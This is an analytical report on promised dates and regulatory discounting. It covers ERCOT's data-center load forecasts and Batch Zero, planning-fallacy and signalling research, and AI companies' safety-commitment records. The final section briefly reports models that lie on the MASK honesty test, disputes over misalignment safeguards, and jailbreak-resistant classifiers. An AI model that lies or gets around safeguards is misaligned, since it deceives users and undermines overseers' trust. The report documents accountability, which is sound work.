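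Advanced Energy United's *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026) announced a review by two consulting firms, which found that most regions were making notable progress. Grid operators were hiring staff and automating parts of their work, as FERC had hoped they would. The review attributed the progress partly to Order 2023 and partly to the operators' own efforts, but found that delays were still common. Advanced Energy United represents companies that want faster connections and was one of the parties that challenged the withdrawal fines, so it had reasons both to praise the order and to ask for more.

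According to the review, the median time in the queue was 60 months in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005. That figure is little evidence of how the new rules are working, because a project that has waited five years joined the queue before they existed.

A fair test is some years away. In October 2025, FERC (2025) was still settling how New York's operator would comply, and the fees cannot begin there until the third round of studies after approval. PJM's three phases alone allow 480 days for each round. Comparing the share of studies that arrive on time before and after the change will also be misleading, because the deadlines are different. A provider that used to miss a 60-day deadline might meet a 150-day one without working any faster.

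Measuring the whole wait would be better. In PJM's first cluster, the three study phases took an average of 455 days in total. But about 700 days passed between the start of phase 1 in January 2024 and December 21, 2025, the date from which PJM counts the period after developers signed their agreements. The other eight months went on steps such as letting developers decide whether to continue and completing the agreements. A late fee on studies doesn't shorten those steps or the construction that follows.

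## How did the Texas grid operator turn late and missing projects into a numerical discount?

Even when a grid study arrives on time, the developer usually doesn't build the project. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks requests to connect power plants and batteries to nearly all of the US grid. Of the capacity developers asked to connect from 2000 to 2020, 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. Developers had withdrawn 75 percent, and the rest was still pending.

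Small projects are somewhat more likely than large ones to start operating. An earlier edition of the laboratory's report, *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), found that 19 percent of the projects requested from 2000 to 2019, but only 13 percent of the capacity, had started operating by the end of 2024.

These figures overstate how often serious developers fail, because the requests date from before federal regulators raised deposits to discourage speculative projects. A signed connection agreement is better evidence of intent, but developers still withdraw more than 40 percent of projects after signing one.

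The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, has to forecast demand years ahead so that companies can build enough power lines and plants. But many of the data centers asking for electricity may never open. In April 2025, ERCOT published a numerical discount for their projected demand, along with the record each number was based on.

### The officers' letters

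ERCOT used to count a large new customer in its forecast only if the customer had signed a contract. A 2023 Texas law required the state's utility commission to also consider demand without a signed agreement when deciding whether a new line was needed. The law did not bind ERCOT directly, but ERCOT changed its rules to match (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025, *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*). From January 2025, a letter from a utility officer vouching for the demand was enough, and ERCOT had to accept it as reasonable.

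Planners have good reason to count customers early. Developers can now build some large projects faster than planners can study and approve the lines to serve them, so a planner who waits for every signature will be late. But a utility earns much of its profit from what it builds, and its officer loses little if the customer never turns up.

Between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, the number of letter-backed projects in the forecast for 2030 rose from 92 to 281, partly because 17 utilities answered instead of 7. The data center growth that utilities expected by 2030 rose from about 30 gigawatts (GW), or 30,000 megawatts (MW), to 78 GW. The highest demand ERCOT had ever served was 85.5 GW, in August 2023, according to Utility Dive. The utilities' figures implied a peak of 218 GW in 2031.

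Their forecast was too high from the start. It put the 2025 peak at 94 GW, but demand that year did not break the 2023 record, though the weather may explain part of the miss. ERCOT had also used the letters in a report that projected the grid would be 6.2 percent short of power at the tightest hour of summer 2026. But in late July of that summer, Cobler (2026) reported in *ERCOT* that the grid was meeting record demand.

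### Three corrections

ERCOT compared earlier promises with what had happened and made three changes to the utilities' numbers.

| Correction | Applied to | Record behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Move the start date back 180 days | All large new customers | Customers due in 2022–2024 started about 220 days late on average |
| Cut demand to 49.8 percent | New data centers | Data centers due in 2022–2024 drew 49.8 percent of what they had requested |
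| Cut demand to 55.4 percent | Projects with only an officer's letter | For projects due in 2024, 55.4 percent of the load was in service by February 2025 |

Roughly speaking, the 180 days allow for slippage, the 49.8 percent for shortfall and the 55.4 percent for non-delivery.

Suppose a utility officer vouches for a 100 MW data center that is due to open on January 1, 2028. ERCOT would expect it at the end of June and count only part of its demand:

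100 MW × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW

With a signed contract, the same data center would count as 49.8 MW. A letter-backed factory would count as 55.4 MW.

Vegas and colleagues did not explain why ERCOT used 180 days when the average was about 220. Even 220 may be too low if it leaves out unfinished projects, as some of the averages for drug trials do.

After the corrections, the forecast had data centers drawing up to 37.9 GW in 2030, or 27 percent of the system's peak, according to Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues in *Predicting the Unpredictable*. That implies a total peak of about 140 GW, a third less than the 208 GW the utilities had forecast. For 2031, RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025) put the additional demand at 60 GW.

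### Does the method count some failures twice?

Multiplying the two percentages is correct only if they measure different things. If 55.4 percent is the chance that a letter-backed project gets built, and 49.8 percent is the share of its request that a finished data center uses, then 27.6 MW is a fair expectation. But if the 49.8 percent already counts projects that never opened, no further cut for non-delivery is needed, and the expectation should be closer to 50 MW. ERCOT described the 49.8 percent only as the experience of data centers "that had 2022-2024 in-service dates", which could mean either.

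Evidence from working data centers supports ERCOT on this point. Rosenberg and colleagues, two of whom work at ERCOT, studied the electricity use of 54 data centers in Texas. Among those with the longest records, peak use leveled off at between 40 and 50 percent of the approved capacity after two years. Finished data centers could therefore account for the whole 49.8 percent, without any canceled projects pulling the figure down. (Only six of the 54 were large AI centers, which may behave differently.)

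The overlap could also come from the letter figure. If ERCOT used a project's power draw to judge how much of its load was "in service," then a data center running at half its request counted as half missing. Applying the 49.8 percent figure would then remove the same shortfall again.

ERCOT almost certainly counted some lateness twice. It checked the 2024 projects in February 2025, when some were only two months overdue. Large customers started about 220 days late on average, so many of the missing projects were probably just delayed. By using the 55.4 percent figure, ERCOT treated those projects as if they would never start, and it then applied the 180-day correction to the others as well.

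That would make the discount too harsh, but it may be too lenient for projects due later. The letter figure is based on projects due in a single year, but ERCOT applied it to projects due as late as 2031. Rosenberg and colleagues object that later projects face more contingencies, and that most of those on the utilities' list lacked identifying information that anyone could check. The letters may also have become less reliable once a letter was enough to get a project into the forecast.

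The researchers checked a sample of 81 listings individually, looking for evidence in permits, satellite images, local news and interviews with developers. Their main forecast stayed close to ERCOT's through 2027 and then rose much more slowly. That makes sense because building a data center in Texas takes 1.5 to 2.5 years, so one that will open in 2027 should already be visible in 2025, whereas one due in 2031 may exist only as a listing. The discount should therefore increase with the time left until the promised date, even though a single percentage is more convenient.

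### One project, three discounts

ERCOT's discount depended on the decision. The table shows how ERCOT would count a 100 MW data center for three purposes.

| Purpose | Delay | With a contract | With only a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether there will be enough power plants | 180 days | 49.8 MW | 27.6 MW |
| Planning transmission lines | None | 100 MW | 27.6 MW |
| Budgeting ERCOT's fee income | 365 days | 49.8 MW | About 10 MW |

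The last row is approximate because the budget depends on annual energy use, not peak demand. It also assumes that ERCOT multiplied its 20 percent factor for letters by the 49.8 percent for data centers, as it did elsewhere.

The cost of being wrong explains most of these differences. ERCOT pays its bills with a fee on electricity use, so it will run short of money if it expects too much demand. If it expects too little, it collects a surplus and can charge less later. So Vegas and colleagues said they wanted a "conservative funding base". They cited no record to support the 365 days or the 20 percent, which look like safety margins.

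In transmission planning, underestimating demand is usually a more serious mistake than overestimating it. If a line is built too late, a paying customer can go without power for years. Building it early costs ratepayers money, but the line will probably be used eventually. Planners therefore have good reason to plan for the date the customer gave, despite the likely delay. Counting contracted data centers in full is harder to justify, since they tend to use half of the power they request, but a utility that has agreed to supply 100 MW must be able to supply it.

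The state commission approved the transmission version on June 5, 2025. It produced a forecast of 150 to 156 GW for 2031 (Haesler, 2025, *2025 RTP Load Update*). Letters still had some influence, because when a utility proposed a particular line, ERCOT would start from its adjusted forecast but still accept the utility's own forecast in the review.

Using several discounts is reasonable, but it mixes what ERCOT expects with how cautious it wants to be. Someone who saw only the 10 MW figure might think ERCOT had found letters nearly worthless. It would be clearer to publish one best estimate for everyone and then add a separate margin for each decision.

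### A forecast of 368 gigawatts

In April 2026 ERCOT published a new preliminary forecast that peak demand would reach 368 GW in 2032, more than four times the record. State lawmakers had told it to include the utilities' data on large customers. Its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, immediately said he believed the figure was too high. The forecast put the summer 2026 peak at 112 GW, while ERCOT itself expected between 90.5 and 98 GW.

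In its April newsletter, ERCOT (2026) counted 445.8 GW of requests from large customers in the queue behind these numbers. Nobody had submitted studies for 321 GW of that, and only 5.9 GW was running.

A fixed percentage discount works poorly when many weak requests are added. If existing demand is taken as 85.5 GW and all growth beyond it is cut to 27.6 percent, the lowest rate ERCOT used for its 2025 demand forecasts, the utilities' 2025 forecast falls from 218 GW to 122 GW and their 2026 forecast falls from 368 GW to 163 GW. The discounted forecast rises by 41 GW even if none of the added requests leads to actual demand. A percentage based on past projects works only if new projects are of similar quality, and developers have little reason to maintain that quality if each request adds to the forecast.

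In May, ERCOT offered the commission two ways to lower the load forecast. It could apply a historical realization rate, which is the share of data centers and similar customers due by March 1, 2026 that had connected. Or it could count only projects that met the entry criteria for Batch Zero, a new one-time study of customers wanting 75 MW or more. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) recommended the Batch Zero option, arguing that the industry had scrutinized its criteria more and that the study would produce a plan for building power lines.

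The commission agreed on June 18. According to the June newsletter from ERCOT (2026), commissioners said that this would ground planning in "actual numbers".

### What counts as ready?

Batch Zero sorts projects into three classes. "Base load" projects are the most advanced and receive all the power they asked for. "Studied load" projects receive whatever the study finds the grid can reliably supply. ERCOT leaves the remaining projects for a later batch. Only base load counts toward the new forecast.

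A project that is not yet running can qualify as base load in several ways, with different requirements. Depending on the route, the developer may have to show that it:

- controls the site, with a deed, lease or purchase option
- has put up financial security or paid its share of the connection costs, which the utility must confirm
- has ordered equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive
- has binding contracts with its builders
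- has a customer for the finished data center

This evidence of readiness is much better than an officer's opinion about the future, because a developer who has paid for a transformer has something to lose. But ERCOT (2026) listed several of these items, including the equipment, the contracts and the customer, as attestations, which are legal declarations the developer can make without attaching the documents. A false statement about a contract is still easier to expose than a hopeful forecast. ERCOT later decided to check the declarations and inspect some of the sites.

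This process has not yet produced a final forecast. The closest available figures come from a preliminary sorting as of July 28, which Vegas (2026) presented to state lawmakers in *ERCOT Update*.

| Preliminary class | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Base load | 150 | 65 |
| Base or studied load, still to be decided | 49 | 25 |
| Studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Left out, no technical model | 47 | 20 |
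| Left out, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

Between 13 and 18 percent of the requested power would count as base load, depending on the undecided projects. Adding that to the 2023 record gives a peak of roughly 150 to 175 GW, which is less than half of the preliminary forecast and close to the 2025 planning figure. This sum is rough because it leaves out ordinary growth and double-counts customers that are already running.

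The estimate of 65 to 90 GW of base load may still be too high, because readiness criteria help show whether a data center will open but not how much electricity it will use. If that load follows the pattern of earlier data centers, it will draw about 32 to 45 GW. ERCOT would need to keep something like its 49.8 percent correction to account for this lower use, even if it no longer needs a discount for projects that never arrive.

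The method could also make the forecast too low, because it gives no weight to the 114 GW of studied load, and some of those projects will surely be built. A historical rate would have counted a fraction of each one. ERCOT could combine the two methods by sorting projects by how ready they are, then tracking how much of the load in each class arrives. There is no record yet of how Batch Zero projects turn out, so the commission chose to get better evidence about each project instead.

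### ERCOT misses its own dates

ERCOT had promised to classify the projects by August 7, 2026, and to have the new forecast in mid-August. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers in the connection process before any could move forward, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT paused the classification the same day.

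The governor's order caused part of the delay. ERCOT also had to check the technical models that developers had submitted, and it told the commission it could not finish by August 7 because of "internal processing constraints" and the varied state of the submissions. Only about 18 percent of the 290 models it had reviewed were acceptable the first time.

The commission gave ERCOT until August 31 to issue conditional classifications. ERCOT missed that date too, saying in *Delayed Issuance of Batch Zero Conditional Classifications* (2026) that it needed more time to validate data. It issued them on September 3, 27 days after the original deadline. A project could still lose its place if it failed the audit or did not fix its model.

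ERCOT decided to hold back the forecast until the classifications were final. It scheduled its audit report for December 10 and a public meeting for December 17. By early December, the forecast was nearly four months late. The full Batch Zero study is due on April 9, 2027, later than the January 29 date in an early draft of the schedule (Mondaq, *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process*). ERCOT has acknowledged that it will probably miss the April date too (Nguyen, *Public Utility Commission of Texas Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Deadline Extensions*).

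The audit delayed strong projects as well as weak ones. Seventeen data centers and cryptocurrency sites, with a planned peak demand of 6.6 GW, had to wait for it even though they needed only ERCOT's final approval to switch on. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a warning from the research firm BNEF that the audit could cost projects up to $15 billion. Discounting projects in a forecast would not have held any of them up. Requiring them to pass an audit first does, and how much this costs them depends partly on how quickly the reviewer can check the evidence.

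## When do firms say "soon", and when do they say "not yet"?

Large electricity customers in Texas started up an average of about 220 days later than promised, but the carmakers who told California in 1964 that they needed until 1967 were ready for 1966. A simple explanation is that the direction of the error depends on what a firm gains or loses by naming an early date. An early date gets a developer a place in the planners' forecast, but it brings a carmaker a strict rule sooner. If this is right, firms will tend to name dates that are too early when the date helps them get permission to sell or build now, and too late when it could set a binding rule.

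Drug companies fit the pattern when they promise a confirmatory trial in return for accelerated approval. In one study, 54 of 100 such trials were late. Navistar fits it with both regulators and investors. It warned the EPA, which could grant relief, that its emissions credits were running out. The SEC alleged that Navistar meanwhile reassured investors, who could sell their shares, that certification of its engine was on track.

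There are exceptions. California had to scale back its demand for zero-emission cars, so carmakers had some reason to ask for more time. Honda said in 1995 that it could meet a standard its rivals called unrealistic, probably because a strict rule hurts the leader least. A drug company should want a distant due date for a study in children, since it will be held to that date later. Yet companies miss most of these dates even though the schedules are already long, which incentives alone don't explain.

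### Honest optimism

People often underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know similar work has run late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honors theses and asked when they expected to submit, and when they would submit if everything went as well as possible or as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

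| Type of prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

Even the worst-case dates were too early for half the students. The averages also leave out four students who had not finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer. The predictions were still useful, because students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77). Multiplying every best estimate by 1.64 would have made the estimates right on average without changing their order.

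In a second experiment, Buehler and colleagues told some students that they would check the predictions against the results. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest, which suggests that the students weren't showing off. On average, students were 74 percent sure they would finish their academic projects by the dates they predicted, but they finished only 37 percent of them by then.

About 81 percent of students with an outside deadline met it, but only 39 percent finished within the time they had predicted. They expected to take 5.9 days, took 11.0, and had 12.9 available.

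In a third experiment, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71 percent of their thoughts were about plans for the task, 3 percent were about possible obstacles, and 7 percent were about past experience. When the researchers later told students to connect their past experience to the prediction, the bias disappeared. Observers who predicted when somebody else would finish overestimated how long the work would take, so outsiders can also discount a promise too much.

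A student writing a thesis is a poor model of a company with a planning department, but Buehler and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul power station equipment.

Honest optimism makes a firm's predicted dates too early, whatever the firm wants. Self-interest adds to this error when the firm is seeking permission to sell, but may partly offset it when the firm is resisting a rule and benefits from a later date. An outsider can therefore be more confident that "soon" is too early than that "not yet" is too late.

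### How much can an interested expert tell a regulator?

Suppose the firm knows exactly how long a fix will take and the regulator doesn't. Crawford and Sobel studied this kind of problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), where an expert sends a message to a decision-maker whose action affects them both. They showed that if the two have somewhat different interests, the expert will in effect reveal only a range that contains the truth. The more their interests diverge, the less the message can convey.

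For example, suppose a fix could take anything up to 12 months, with every length equally likely. The regulator wants to plan for the true date, and the firm wants the regulator to plan for a date one month too early. Each dislikes a plan that is too early for its purposes as much as one that is equally too late. If the regulator believed exact dates, the firm would announce a date one month too early, so the regulator can't believe them.

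The firm can still credibly say either "within eight months" or "longer than eight months". The regulator then plans for the middle of the stated range, four months in the first case and ten in the second. A firm that needs exactly eight months would like the regulator to plan for seven. Four and ten are equally far from seven, so this firm doesn't care which message it sends. A firm with a faster fix prefers the first message and a firm with a slower one prefers the second, so neither gains by lying.

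If the firm wants the regulator to plan for a date *b* months too early, the dividing line falls at 6 + 2*b* months. When *b* reaches three, the line reaches 12 months, so every firm says "soon" and the regulator learns nothing from the answer.

This model assumes that lying carries no penalty and that nobody can check the claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with a second kind of model, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. The second kind fits test results and patient enrollment records better. A firm with good results has a strong reason to show them, so a regulator can reasonably suspect the worst when a firm withholds its results.

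### Reasons not to find out

A firm that opposes a rule can also avoid learning how to comply with it, and then truthfully say "not yet". *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models car emissions rules as a game in which companies hold back research to influence the standard. A successful experiment helps a carmaker meet the limit, but also gives the regulator a reason to keep or tighten it.

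A firm can more easily avoid a rule by being unready for it if every other firm is unready too. Gersbach and Glazer's *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* considers rules that work only if firms make expensive investments in advance. If the firms don't invest, the regulator has to either shut down the industry or drop the rule. Firms that expect the regulator to drop the rule have no reason to invest. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

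Gersbach and Glazer found that a tax on emissions may not stop firms from holding back investment together, but tradable permits do. A firm that has cut its emissions can sell its spare permits, which are worth most when few others have invested, so it is harder for firms to keep holding back together. *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (2005) proposes another solution, taxing some firms to pay for subsidies to others.

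However, American carmakers installed catalysts in the 1970s even though they knew the government would hesitate to shut them down, which the theory doesn't seem to explain. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, suggested that they could not be sure of getting relief. In this model, the agency always wants to enforce its standard, partly to please the congressional committee that controls its budget. A president may prefer to relax the standard but may be too weak or too busy to overrule the agency, and the firm doesn't know whether this is the case.

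Let *P* be the probability that the firm gets relief, and let *r* be how many times more expensive late work is than the same amount of early work. In the last round of the model, the firm's early investment, as a share of the amount that would be best for society, is:

(1 − *P*)(1 + *r*) / (1 + (1 − *P*)*r*)

If late work costs twice as much and the firm thinks it has a 50 percent chance of relief, it makes 75 percent of the ideal early investment. At a 90 percent chance, it makes 25 percent. It invests nothing early only when it is certain of relief. A regulator can therefore get firms to do a good deal of work even if they doubt it will hold firm.

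Once the government has relaxed a standard a few times, firms may be less likely to doubt that it will do so again. Kleit notes that carmakers asked for relief from fuel economy standards in 1984 and 1985 and got it. But the government waited until the model years had started to grant it, so carmakers at least did not get an early answer.

### Do firms exaggerate how hard a rule will be?

Studies of what regulations cost give some indirect evidence, because firms that say a rule is too expensive are claiming that it is hard to meet, as are firms that say they need more time.

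*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules. The predicted total was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. However, for rules from the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency, the predicted cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, was too low about as often as it was too high. Some actual totals were low because firms did not fully comply, so they don't show that compliance was cheap.

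Industry predictions look worse than these, which came from government agencies. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) describes a 1980 study in which industry overestimated capital costs for four of five rules, while the EPA overestimated them for three. In a 1997 study of 12 rules, the economist Hart Hodges found that every industry estimate was too high and that 11 were more than double the later figure, though some of those later figures were also forecasts.

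Simpson warns against reading too much into such counts. Suppose an agency predicts that a rule will cost $100 million, and the true cost is equally likely to be $50 million or $150 million. The prediction is right on average, but the ratio of predicted to actual cost will be either 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33 and makes the agency look biased. Using a test that avoids this problem on 18 rules, he could not reject the hypothesis that the estimates were unbiased. But a test on so few rules could easily miss a real bias, and skewed costs are an unconvincing explanation for a record as lopsided as the one Hodges found.

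Later reviews have not settled the matter. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits in 34 comparisons. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and could not determine whether costs usually turn out higher or lower than predicted. For one rule, the EPA had expected far more cellulosic ethanol, a fuel made from grasses and farm waste, than producers supplied.

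In public construction, by contrast, the people making the estimates usually want the project to go ahead. In an earlier version of their study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) recount how Robert Moses, who ran New York's public works for decades, deliberately underestimated costs to win quick approval. He raised the estimates after construction had begun, when legislators were too committed to stop. In eight American cities, local officials who wanted federal money for rail lines underestimated the costs and "grossly" overestimated the number of passengers. Federal water projects, however, tended to cost less than estimated.

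The form of a regulation can also affect whether a firm has reason to overstate or understate its costs. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Evan Kwerel on firms that report their cleanup costs to a regulator. If the regulator will charge a fee for pollution, firms gain by understating these costs, because a low fee then seems sufficient. If it will issue tradable permits, firms gain by overstating them, because the regulator may then issue more permits.

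There are innocent reasons for high estimates too. An analyst who is asked what a proposed rule will cost may look up the price of existing equipment, since the company has little reason to pay engineers to find something better before the rule is final. Compliance also gets cheaper over time. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, a substitute for a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer. From 1991, most new American cars with air conditioning used it. A company that said "not yet" in 1986 would have been right, but a regulator looking back from 1991 might have wrongly accused it of exaggerating.

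### What happens once firms know the discount?

Suppose a firm expects a fix to take six months but wants the regulator to plan for four, so it says four. The regulator notices that such fixes take 1.5 times as long as promised and announces that it will multiply every estimate by 1.5. The firm now says 2.7 months, which the regulator converts back to four. When the fix arrives after six months, it has taken 2.25 times as long as promised. If the regulator raises its multiplier to 2.25, the firm will say 1.8 months next time.

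Discounting most hurts a careful firm that expects to take six months and says so, because the regulator plans for nine months under the first multiplier and 13.5 under the second. The firm must then either promise earlier dates than it expects or watch less scrupulous competitors get permission first. Firms resisting a rule could do the opposite, giving later dates to a regulator known to move them earlier.

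The spiral can't go on forever, because a firm that promises a fix next week but hasn't started work is easy to catch. Keeping the discount secret might also slow the spiral, but a public agency usually has to explain its reasoning, as the D.C. Circuit told the EPA in 1973. It is better to base the discount on things a firm can't change by rewording its promise, as ERCOT did when it began asking about land, equipment and contracts.

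### Rewarding accurate dates

A regulator can protect careful firms by keeping a separate record for each one. New firms will have short records, so it should combine them with the record of the wider group. Suppose 46 percent of comparable promises arrive on time, as with the confirmatory drug trials, and one firm has met both of its two dates. The regulator might give the group record the weight of four earlier promises:

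(2 + 4 × 0.46) / (2 + 4) = 64 percent

If the firm then meets all ten of its next deadlines, the estimate rises to 85 percent. The weight of four is a judgment, and it should be larger if firms in the group resemble one another. The regulator also has to measure delays from the original date, as the FDA does for most of its studies.

Firms could also state a probability, for example that a fix has a 60 percent chance of being ready by March 1. A scoring rule can then reward them for reporting it honestly. The Brier score, one of the oldest such rules, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the fix arrives on time and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

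Suppose the firm really believes the chance is 60 percent. The table shows the score it should expect from three different statements.

| Stated probability | Score if on time | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The firm does best by saying what it believes. Exaggerating by 30 percentage points adds 0.09 (0.30 squared) to its expected score, and lower scores are better. By this measure, the students in the second experiment did badly. If each had stated the average confidence of 74 percent, their average score on the academic projects would have been about 0.37. They could have done better by saying 50 percent every time, which scores 0.25.

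But a score encourages honesty only if it matters enough to the firm. If claiming 90 percent wins a permission worth $1 million, the regulator would have to charge more than $11 million per point to make honesty the better choice. At that rate, even an honest firm would owe about $2.7 million on average. The regulator could refund the average charge to every firm, which would leave each with nearly the same reason to be honest. Small exaggerations would still cost little, so firms would be tempted to claim a probability just above any fixed threshold for approval.

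There is some evidence, reported in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, that rewarding accurate predictions reduces the bias, while rewarding people for finishing quickly makes it worse. Telling people that someone will check is probably not enough, since it made no difference to the students.

A firm can also get an excellent score by choosing a date so distant that it is almost certain to meet it. To prevent this, a regulator could ask for the probability that the fix will be ready within three, six and twelve months. But a firm that gave itself a 10 percent chance of finishing within three months would score badly if it finished in two, so it might withhold a working fix to protect its score. The regulator could let firms revise their forecasts as work progresses, and score each forecast over the period it was in effect.

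## What have AI companies promised about safeguard dates, and what did they deliver?

Most promises about AI safeguards have no calendar date. A company typically says it will have a safeguard ready before its models reach some dangerous level of ability, and nobody knows when that will happen. Dates appear mainly in pledges made at government summits and in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals resemble the study schedules that drug companies agree on with the FDA. The record is only a few years old and draws heavily on Anthropic's promises, but it includes long delays as well as a few early deliveries.

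### Safeguards that are due when a model becomes dangerous

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The policy originally consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to put in place a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

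A promise like this can protect the public better than a date can, because if the safeguard is late, the model has to wait for it and the delay exposes nobody. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and led the policy's later rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that without something like the policy, the company's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards.

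But someone has to decide when a model has passed the threshold. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but Anthropic (2026) explained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

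A company can also change what counts as ready. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its list of past changes that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees would be able to steal one. That may be right, but Karnofsky recalls that some people had expected the safeguards to stop even technical staff with authorized access, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Whether ASL-3 fell short when it arrived therefore depends on which version of the standard an outsider uses.

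Companies sometimes disagree with outsiders about whether a safeguard was due at all. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

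Google had a similar dispute the same month over Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. After an update, Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later that Google had also run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, the documentation was seven days late, though the testing may not have been. (Gallagher works with the Midas Project, a watchdog that looks for such violations, so these cases are not a random sample.)

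### The Seoul deadline

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, many companies pledged to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Seven of the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had signed the pledge. Five of those seven had published a framework by June 2026, but Mistral, a French company, and Z.ai, a Chinese one, had not, almost 16 months after the deadline.

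Five out of seven is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Of the four companies that still had to produce one, only Meta finished on time.

The fourth company, xAI, had a draft by the Paris deadline, but Gallagher says it consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version, released on August 20, 2025, came about six months after that deadline and 102 days after a later one xAI had set for itself. It contained a clear rule, which many frameworks lack: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent, and said the rule did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

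OpenAI also made promises outside the summits. In July 2023 it said that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to a new team working on the alignment of very advanced AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI broke up the team that month. That same month, it announced Media Manager, a tool to let artists and writers control whether AI companies train on their work, and said it aimed to have it in place by 2025. The tool had not appeared when 2025 began, and a former employee told TechCrunch they could not remember anyone working on it.

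Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that it aimed to implement its first framework fully by early 2025. The Future of Life Institute still listed implementation as "in progress" in mid-2026. By then the company had expanded the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used internally, so it may have fully implemented the original version and still been working on the expanded one. Meta has promised to publish a model spec, a description of how its models should behave. The Future of Life Institute mentions no date for the spec and found that Meta had not published one by June 2026.

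| Company | Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Publish a safety framework | February 2025 | Published February 3, 2025 |
| xAI | Publish a safety framework | February 2025 | Draft in February, fuller version on August 20, 2025 |
| Mistral and Z.ai | Publish a safety framework | February 2025 | Nothing published by June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Implement its first framework | Early 2025 | Expanded version still in progress in mid-2026 |
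| OpenAI | Give 20 percent of its computing power to alignment | July 2027 | Team broken up in May 2024 |
| OpenAI | Release Media Manager | 2025 | Not available when 2025 began |
| Meta | Publish a model spec | No date given | Nothing published by June 2026 |

These cases became known partly because something went wrong, so they can't show how often AI companies miss their dates. In several of them, though, the company failed to deliver at all, rather than delivering late.

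### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's roadmap avoids part of this problem because the company published its goals before anyone knew how they would turn out. It set the first goals on February 19, 2026. The table covers the seven goals the company had closed by October 19, based on its own archive and change log. All but one of the dates are in 2026.

| Goal | Set | Target | Stated confidence | Later change | Outcome |
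|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | Feb 19 | Apr 1 | High | None | Finished Mar 29 |
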